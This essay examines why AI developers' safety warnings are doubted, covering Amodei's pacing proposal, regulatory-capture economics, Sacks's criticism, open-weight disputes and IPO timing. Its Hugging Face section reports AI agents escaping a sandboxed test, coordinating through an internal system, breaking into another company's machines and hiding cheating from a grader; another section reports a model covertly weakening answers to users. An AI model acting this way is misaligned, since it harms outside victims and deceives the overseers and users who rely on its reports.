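# Why AI developers' safety warnings are doubted: competition, incentives and public trust

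## AI developers' warnings and the dispute over them

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that these systems could cause a catastrophe and ask governments to regulate them. Some listeners think the warnings are sincere and largely right. Others suspect a commercial motive, because a company that helps write its industry's rules can shape them to suit itself, and calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it to investors. The dispute goes back to at least 2019. A White House official had publicly joined it by October 2025, and it reached the courts in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the whole industry slow down.

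Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes for the lead in the field with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amodei (2026) made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had attacked another company's computers without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could seize the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

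Amodei's remedy is pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or mount a cyberattack, and researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. He argues that they can learn about them from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

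The plan has three steps. Under the first, each leading company gives a team of outsiders, whom Amodei calls embedded evaluators, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a candidate, and cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks, as a precedent. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. According to the International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

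The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" that would let the companies hold certain safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He thought regulation of all US frontier companies would work better, because it would bind those that refuse to cooperate. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels of such agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. It also points to a tension in the plan, since Amodei wants the United States to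 slow down while widening its lead over China through controls on chip exports and tighter security.

Three rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms, but he disagreed with Amodei about timing, saying OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that he thought the essay pointed in the right direction, with details still to work out, and that he tied it to his company's call for an industry standards body.

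President Donald Trump called the talk of danger a "hoax" within days, and David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, dismissed it as fearmongering. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow their products down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. The coordination they describe consists largely of the public statements of 12 September, so the suit offers little evidence so far of a secret agreement. In October *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, used similar language for a different complaint, that the rules Amodei wants would hurt young companies that could not afford to comply. Evidence that leading companies agreed to hold back their own products would not show that they sought rules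 to keep newcomers out, which is a separate offence.

### Earlier warnings, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fluent prose, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, co-wrote the paper that introduced the model. People who distrust the warnings still cite the episode as a false alarm. Defenders of the decision reply that a staged release is meant to show whether a danger is real while there is still time to act.

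In 2023 AI developers gave much graver warnings and asked for legislation. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new government agency should license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability. Two weeks later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei testified in the Senate that July and, according to The American Conservative, warned of misuse in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and biology, and recommended a system of testing and auditing.

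The state can refuse a licence, so from then on critics of the developers' motives had something specific to object to. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear. Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation and disagreed with it in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

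In 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, as OpenAI had done with the less dangerous GPT-2. It released Claude Mythos Preview, which has a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, only to selected organisations. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) used the model's cyber risk as its main example in calling for stricter law. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency rules, which require developers to publish how they test their models and guard against misuse. Amodei now wanted mandatory testing and, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), government power to stop dangerous models. This was a real change, but a smaller one than it appears, because he had already asked for testing in his 2023 testimony.

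The next warning came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, should that become necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that competition puts each company and each country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that the number of signatories later passed 1,300 and that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. The statement is therefore hard to classify, because employees signed in their own names but their employers were content for them to make the request. In September, Jacob Coxon,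 an Anthropic researcher, went further and resigned.

Amodei has since published a second part to the September essay, with five elements that he considers the minimum for any AI law. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects because he wants more caution. He calls Anthropic's idea of responsible practice "still woefully inadequate" and argues that by racing to lead the field, the company pushes others to race as well.

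### The Hugging Face incident

Much of this dispute stems from a test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws, and had switched off certain safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability, according to its technical report. The agents were supposed to work separately in a sandbox, a test environment without internet access, but they turned an internal software system into a message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* cites figures from METR, a nonprofit, that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had accidentally set the agents impossible tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers, then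 tried to hide the cheating from the automated grader. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no sign of tampering in the public models. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and it disclosed its own part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The fullest account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short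 leash* reports that the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and were allowed to study only the week of the attack, although the episode lasted two months.

The victim found the break-in and made it public before the developer knew that anything was wrong, so nobody can put the event down to a developer's publicity. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the hacks of 2026 show a technology beyond control or plain negligence across the industry. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, leans towards negligence and says that AI companies often ignore security practices that other industries settled long ago. Neither explanation settles whether Amodei's forecast about the next 6 to 12 months is right, because that depends on how fast capability grows and how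 well companies repair their defences. Still, the incident persuaded people who had not been persuaded by talk of extinction. The writer Jasmine Sun describes in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* how a public already angry about data centres began to worry about swarms of agents too.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-2 was one in 2019 but is far from one now. Rules for "frontier" developers therefore need a threshold, and whoever sets it decides which companies must comply.

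Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access to the model. Anthropic's models are closed, and its executives have often spoken about the risks of open weights, which is one reason people doubt its motives. In July 2026 more than 270 American companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter opposing early restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not sign. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports Amodei's answer that Anthropic had never sought a ban and wanted safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

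Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The term describes a result, whatever the companies intended, so a company may cause capture while believing that it is protecting people. A company that deliberately seeks capture may also fail to achieve it.

Credibility also differs from trust. Credibility is how far a listener treats a speaker's statement as evidence that it is true. Trust in a company is willingness to rely on it to act well. A person can believe a company's warning and still refuse to rely on the company. Karpf (2026) comes close to this position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which recommends taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

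### Three questions that people run together

Much of the public argument over AI developers' warnings confuses three questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the proposed remedy would help the speaker. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. That is a fair question about the remedy. But an answer of "never" would show at most that Amodei expects Anthropic to survive the rules he proposes. It would not show whether agents can escape human control, which depends on the agents themselves.

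Developers can sincerely believe their warnings and still be wrong about the danger or how to address it. Albergotti, who has reported on technology companies for years, judged that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it", but this is one journalist's reading of their character. The American Conservative grants that Amodei may have benevolent intentions but opposes his plan. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti cites, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but calls the company hypocritical for continuing to build AI. Amodei's proposals would also affect a company's interests in different ways. It might profit from export controls on a rival's chips but lose time and secrecy by having evaluators work alongside its staff.

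A developer's motive to exaggerate is a reason for caution when listeners have only the developer's word to go on. Recursive self-improvement inside a company's own laboratories is one such case, because outsiders see little of it.

The dispute concerns the developers' motives, the size of the danger and the effects of the warnings. Sacks and others say developers use safety warnings to control who may build or use advanced AI. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution also seem meant to win over investors before the companies sell shares to the public (published in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, considers the warnings a distraction from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Jensen Huang, the chief executive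 of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the alarm is excessive. Amodei and the employees who signed the July statement say that the danger is real and that no company can deal with it alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, agrees about the danger but believes the companies' talk of pacing weakens the political will to address it.

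## The charge that safety warnings keep competitors out

The gatekeeping charge is that developers use safety warnings to control who may build or use advanced AI. The charge could hold even if the developers believe their warnings. Politicians need a public reason to restrict an industry, and fear of catastrophe is a strong one. They also need technical advice, much of which comes from the companies that already build frontier models. Those companies have lawyers, safety teams and billions of dollars, so a rule they can comply with may be too expensive for a newcomer. If governments adopt enough rules of that kind, a few approved companies will own the technology and everyone else will have to pay them for access.

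### The economics behind the charge

The theory goes back to George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who disputed the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually secures its own regulation and benefits from it. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, action against substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. Butter producers, for example, wanted the state to suppress margarine. Stigler argued that industries often succeed because a rule can be worth a fortune to a few companies while costing each consumer very little, so the companies lobby for it and few consumers find it worthwhile to object. In return, the industry has to give politicians votes or money. Open-weight models threaten companies that sell access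 to closed models much as margarine threatened butter producers, which is why so much of the present dispute is about open weights.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes how a company may profit by pushing up its competitors' costs. Rivals with higher costs produce less, which raises the market price, so the company may gain straight away even if no rival goes out of business. A company that instead cuts its prices to ruin competitors loses money first and can only hope to recover it later. Salop and Scheffman counted lobbying for burdensome regulation among the ways to raise rivals' costs.

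Such a rule usually also raises costs for the company that asks for it. If the company sells as much as before, it still gains when the rule raises its price by more than its average cost. Suppose a large company sells 100 million subscriptions, and a new rule costs it $1 per subscription but costs its smaller rivals $4. If the rivals cut back and the market price rises by $2, the large company gains $100 million. If the price rises by only 50 cents, it loses $50 million.

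A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, does not increase the cost of supplying each additional subscription. It raises prices only if it drives some rivals out or deters new ones. The burden is greatest for small companies. Anthropic was earning revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion in August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* An audit costing $20 million a year, again an invented figure, would take about 0.03 per cent of that revenue, but a fifth of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. If the rule exempts small companies, though, a startup pays nothing, and the burden falls on large companies and those about to become large.

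Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist in the federal government, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules can attract honest support. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for it on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to support it. The Baptists could still have been right about alcohol, even though the bootleggers benefited.

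Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an Italian opinion column, applied both ideas to Amodei's pacing essay. The columnist argues that Anthropic admits evaluators to its own offices and gains an advantage once the state forces its rivals to do the same, making it both the preacher and the bootlegger. But requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators would only remove the disadvantage Anthropic has from bearing that burden alone. Anthropic would come out ahead only if evaluators burdened its rivals more than they burdened Anthropic. That may be true of a company with a small safety staff, but the columnist offers no figures.

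### David Sacks's case

Libertarians suspected Anthropic of trying to keep competitors out before Sacks made the charge. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in The New York Times against a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the magazine Reason responded with an opinion piece titled *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. The headline overstates Amodei's request. He wanted a national transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap in the meantime. Reason quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute against him, but Mittelsteadt also thought national transparency rules were "absolutely the way to go". He disagreed with Amodei about letting 50 states write their own rules.

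Sacks, a venture capitalist, made his accusation on 14 October 2025 in response to Jack Clark's essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, which argued that people must admit AI can threaten humanity before they can tame it. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reported that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the White House had backed the moratorium, and Anthropic endorsed a California law, SB 53, after the moratorium failed. Axios also asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from moneyed technology interests.

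A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempted companies with yearly revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The exemption answers the complaint about startups, at least for that law. He also argued that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This argument is weaker, because a company can welcome startups that build products on Claude and still want very few to train competing models.

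By 27 March 2026, Sacks was making the charge more carefully. On the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, he objected to a "permissioning regime" that would require companies to get Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, he conceded that Anthropic might have ideological reasons rather than a wish to freeze out competitors. He still considered the regime regulatory capture because it would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". Proving Anthropic's sincerity would not refute this version of the charge, which concerns only the rules' effect on new entrants.

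In May Sacks compared Anthropic's growth to the rise of Standard Oil's monopoly, according to a summary of the podcast by Shortform (2026). In July he said that treating Chinese open-weight models as tainted by intellectual property theft, as some people wanted to do, would put a dagger through the heart of American open source. His examples in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) were two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. He added that Anthropic did not want the competition.

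The dispute grew more personal in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and he pointed to exemptions based on revenue or spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, but denied that this would leave only one company or a few. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. He thought frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" and accused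 Amodei of thinking it too powerful to distribute.

Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. He wrote that restaurants in San Francisco have to obey food safety and labour laws, and the city still has more than 3,000 of them. He conceded that big chains find compliance easier. The comparison is evidence against the claim that regulation by itself ends competition. It is less helpful for frontier AI, where few companies can afford to compete and losing even one would matter more than losing a restaurant.

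On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), he claimed that the two companies have a duopoly on frontier AI and say that their lead is growing. He argued that the frontier would slow down if they did, so they need no antitrust waiver, approval process or evaluators to police competitors who are already behind them. He added that they have commercial reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product liability claims and because customers dislike unpredictable models. Sacks concluded that if they refused to slow down without their preferred regulations, the public would know that they had been seeking regulatory capture or staging an "election-season psyop". The next day he told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic can make advanced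 AI safe or let someone else run the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

He was right that companies can slow down alone. OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and in August it was still holding back some of its largest training runs, as Kahn reported. Anthropic's offer was conditional. Lawfare quotes an essay in which the company said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

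Sacks was less fair about what Amodei had asked for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted companies to start working together voluntarily while legislators wrote the laws. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone. Amodei sought the government's help with forms of coordination between competitors that might break the law. Sacks dismissed the need for that help, yet in the same post he suggested that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence, which would be an agreement between competitors.

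He also told CBS that China would race ahead if the United States paused all development. If so, a company that slows down alone risks giving up its lead while the danger grows elsewhere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this problem in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. A company that had invented the danger to obtain regulation would carry on at full speed, but so might a company that feared the danger and expected its rivals to overtake it. Sacks's test therefore cannot distinguish between the two. Slowing down would not prove good faith either, since he had just called it "good business".

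The conservative commentator Erick Erickson argued in a Townhall opinion column that audits are a fixed expense that a large company can absorb and a startup cannot, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic real money. This economic reasoning is fair, and it is a reason to ask why Amodei's essay favours audits and, by Erickson's account, leaves out liability. Other parts of the column are unreliable. Erickson dates Sacks's Sunday post to a Friday. He also expects an approval process based on model size to favour Anthropic over startups, although a size threshold would normally exempt small models. He says that Claude wrote most of the column and concluded that the evidence looked like a campaign for capture, but a chatbot's agreement with the person prompting it is poor evidence.

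### Konwinski and the limits on Claude Fable 5

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, rejects Sacks's suspicions but still objects to the gatekeeping. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he considers many leaders of the frontier companies thoughtful people with a hard job. But he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who may work at the frontier, which research they may do and how much of the technology others may see.

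Konwinski argues that because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, the universities behind many of the underlying discoveries cannot afford to work at that level. A scientist who wants to do so has to join one of the companies or depend on its permission. Konwinski thinks this is bad for safety as well as for competition, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could look for mistakes and challenge accepted ideas. He contrasts frontier AI with the internet, which grew on open protocols that anyone could use without asking a telephone company. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with large amounts of computing power, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, though he admits that it would not match the biggest companies' budgets.

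Amodei's answers to Sacks do not resolve this complaint. Exempting startups from a law does not help a scientist who cannot get access to a frontier model, and companies can keep people out without a law. Sacks's advice does not help either, because two companies that slowed down on their own terms would still make the decisions.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had made a related argument about government licences in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He predicted that a licensing board for frontier models would become perhaps the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for capture. People with full access to a model can retrain and study it, so they would gain a growing advantage over everyone limited to a restricted service. Howard wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI instead, because he thought developing a model could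 not do harm until somebody used it. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this distinction because it happened during an internal test. A law covering only finished products in risky fields such as medicine would not have applied to that test.

Konwinski's main example concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as its first model of the powerful Mythos class for the general public. On one page of the 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with frontier AI development. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, which covers requests about such things as the systems that train large models and the design of AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal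 activity or adjusting a small number of its parameters. Users would not be told when this happened, whereas those who asked about dangerous biology or hacking were openly passed to a less capable model. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Critics reacted fiercely, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Howard pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else's.

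Anthropic gave way within about a day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", but it dropped only the secrecy and kept the restriction. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their software to Claude receive a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but said abolishing the restriction would be much better. He also quotes Anthropic's explanation for the original choice, which has as much to do with the launch date as with safety. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to build, while a hidden one could be narrower and let the company ship quickly with few false alarms.

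Konwinski describes the policy as applying when users "appeared to be using the model to train competing AI systems". According to the system card, the subject of the request triggered the limits, so a university researcher with nothing to sell could have triggered them by asking about chip design. The policy was therefore broader than Konwinski suggests, though Anthropic justified it partly on the grounds that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion column in The American Conservative, is less accurate. It says that researchers discovered the covert limits, which Anthropic had disclosed, and blames those limits for driving security researchers to open models, although Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity had been visible from the start.

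This episode supports the gatekeeping charge more directly than any other. Anthropic's other stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. That is a real safety concern, but the measure also protected Anthropic from competitors, and if the company had applied the concern consistently, it would have limited its own researchers too. However, a company trying to sabotage rivals secretly would probably not have published the plan, even deep in a long document. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to hinder rivals in the name of safety, but much weaker evidence that it did not believe in the danger.

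Konwinski's commons would face the same problem of access. If its models could help design a biological weapon, somebody would have to decide which researchers may use them, and he does not say who. A public body would have a better claim than a company to make that decision, but it would still be restricting access.

### The open-weight letter

The next dispute was over open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on these models. Its supporters include Amazon, Meta, Google, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and foreign companies such as Mistral and SAP. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier company that declined to support it.

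The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them and cannot easily trace modified versions. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, but accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

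Commercial interest explains many of the signatures. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia sells more chips when people run more models, whoever made them, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models that only they control. OpenAI and Google still signed, so a company's business does not determine its position. They gave up little by signing, however, because the letter does not oblige anyone to release weights. Databricks and Perplexity, the companies Konwinski co-founded, signed too. Anyone who discounts Amodei's arguments because of his company's interests should discount the signatories' arguments for the same reason.

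In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would do nothing about his two main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do with a secret model. The other is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a capable model, and they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked the government to require safety tests, keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop industrial-scale distillation.

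He declined to sign because he disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions. The signatories have some evidence from cybersecurity. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the July attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, and the company used open models that it could run itself. The attack is also poor evidence against open weights, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, which it had not released for download.

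The policy Amodei describes would not ban open models, but it could still reduce the competition they offer. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and repair a faulty safeguard later, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. A closed model might therefore pass a strict misuse test that an open model with the same abilities would fail. Amodei allows for that possibility and says that new training methods may make open models safer. A crackdown on distillation would help Anthropic more directly, by making it harder for others to train models on Claude's outputs. It might also leave companies like Cursor with weaker open models to build on.

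### Motive, danger and remedy

Critics often treat a commercial motive as if it ruled out the danger. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei to a brand-name drug maker who designs the approval process for generics and makes it too expensive for them to enter the market. Such a process would be scandalous, but the remedy would be a fairer process, and generics would still need testing. The column also presents Amodei's call for government power to block unsafe models as a restriction on open source, although he has asked for the same tests for closed models, including his own.

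The opposite mistake is to treat a real danger as justifying any remedy a developer proposes. A remedy has to reduce the danger and should exclude no more people than necessary. Anthropic's hidden limits did not meet the second requirement, by the company's own admission, since it soon found that it could operate visible ones. Safety tests that apply only to highly capable models are better than a licence that every developer needs, if the tests detect the dangers that matter. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market, which is a reason to care who sets the pace even if his concern is genuine.

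Stigler's theory also requires an industry to have political power to obtain the rules it wants, a condition Anthropic's critics tend to overlook. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political action committee that supports AI regulation, according to MRC Free Speech America, but it has had little influence over the current administration. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Axios reported that in the summer the White House raised a security flaw in Anthropic's models, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the resulting export controls took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. A company in that position takes a considerable risk when it asks the government for more power to block models. Later administrations may be friendlier, though, and they could still use a power that Congress creates now.

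## The charge that warnings are advertising or distraction

A company can gain from a warning even if no government acts on it, because calling its product dangerous also advertises the product's power to investors and customers. Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes through surveillance, warfare and data centres' use of land, water and electricity. Critics often make the two accusations together, but whether warnings work as advertising depends on why people buy shares and software, while whether they distract depends on what the public, journalists and lawmakers neglect.

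### Warnings and the stock market

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public before they sharpened their warnings in 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported in December that Anthropic had hired a law firm to work on an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its S-1, the form that describes a company's finances and risks to US regulators and investors. Three days later it published a post about AI's growing role in building AI, according to Memorandum's *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026). OpenAI announced its own preliminary filing at about the same time. On 8 June OpenAI predicted that AI systems would be designing and training their successors, with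 little human help, by March 2028.

The critics who noticed these dates disagree about what the companies are advertising. Gary Marcus, an academic known for attacking AI hype, sees an advertisement for their caution. He said the two companies' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a hostile public, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the American housing crash of 2008, thinks the companies are advertising their power, and in September he called the warnings self-serving. He argued that Chinese and open-source developers are eroding the American leaders' advantage, which a slowdown would protect, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He added that the talk of danger makes the leaders' technology look more valuable.

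Burry applied the same explanation to OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026. Altman had said that the current focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment" for a listing, and that OpenAI could handle such questions more easily as a private company. Burry replied that the delay bought time and strengthened the story of a technology so powerful that it needs extraordinary precautions. But if listing and postponing a listing both count as proof of a sales motive, it is hard to see what would count against it. Altman's decision is not good evidence of sincerity either, because OpenAI went on raising private money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites sources who said in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's listing.

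Burry has money at stake too. Gizmodo's *‘The Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Bets Against AI Hype* reported that in September 2025 his fund held put options on Nvidia and the software company Palantir, which gain value when those companies' share prices fall. A year later he was still betting on a fall in AI shares, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Ünlü yatırımcı yapay zeka çöküş beklentisini erkene çekti*. He gains if investors decide AI is overrated, much as Amodei gains if they decide it is about to transform the world.

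The companies mainly reply that their warnings are long-standing. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to OpenAI's recent pause in training, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Amodei, accused of exaggerating risks to help the business, said in November 2025 that people could already verify some of his claims and that others would depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

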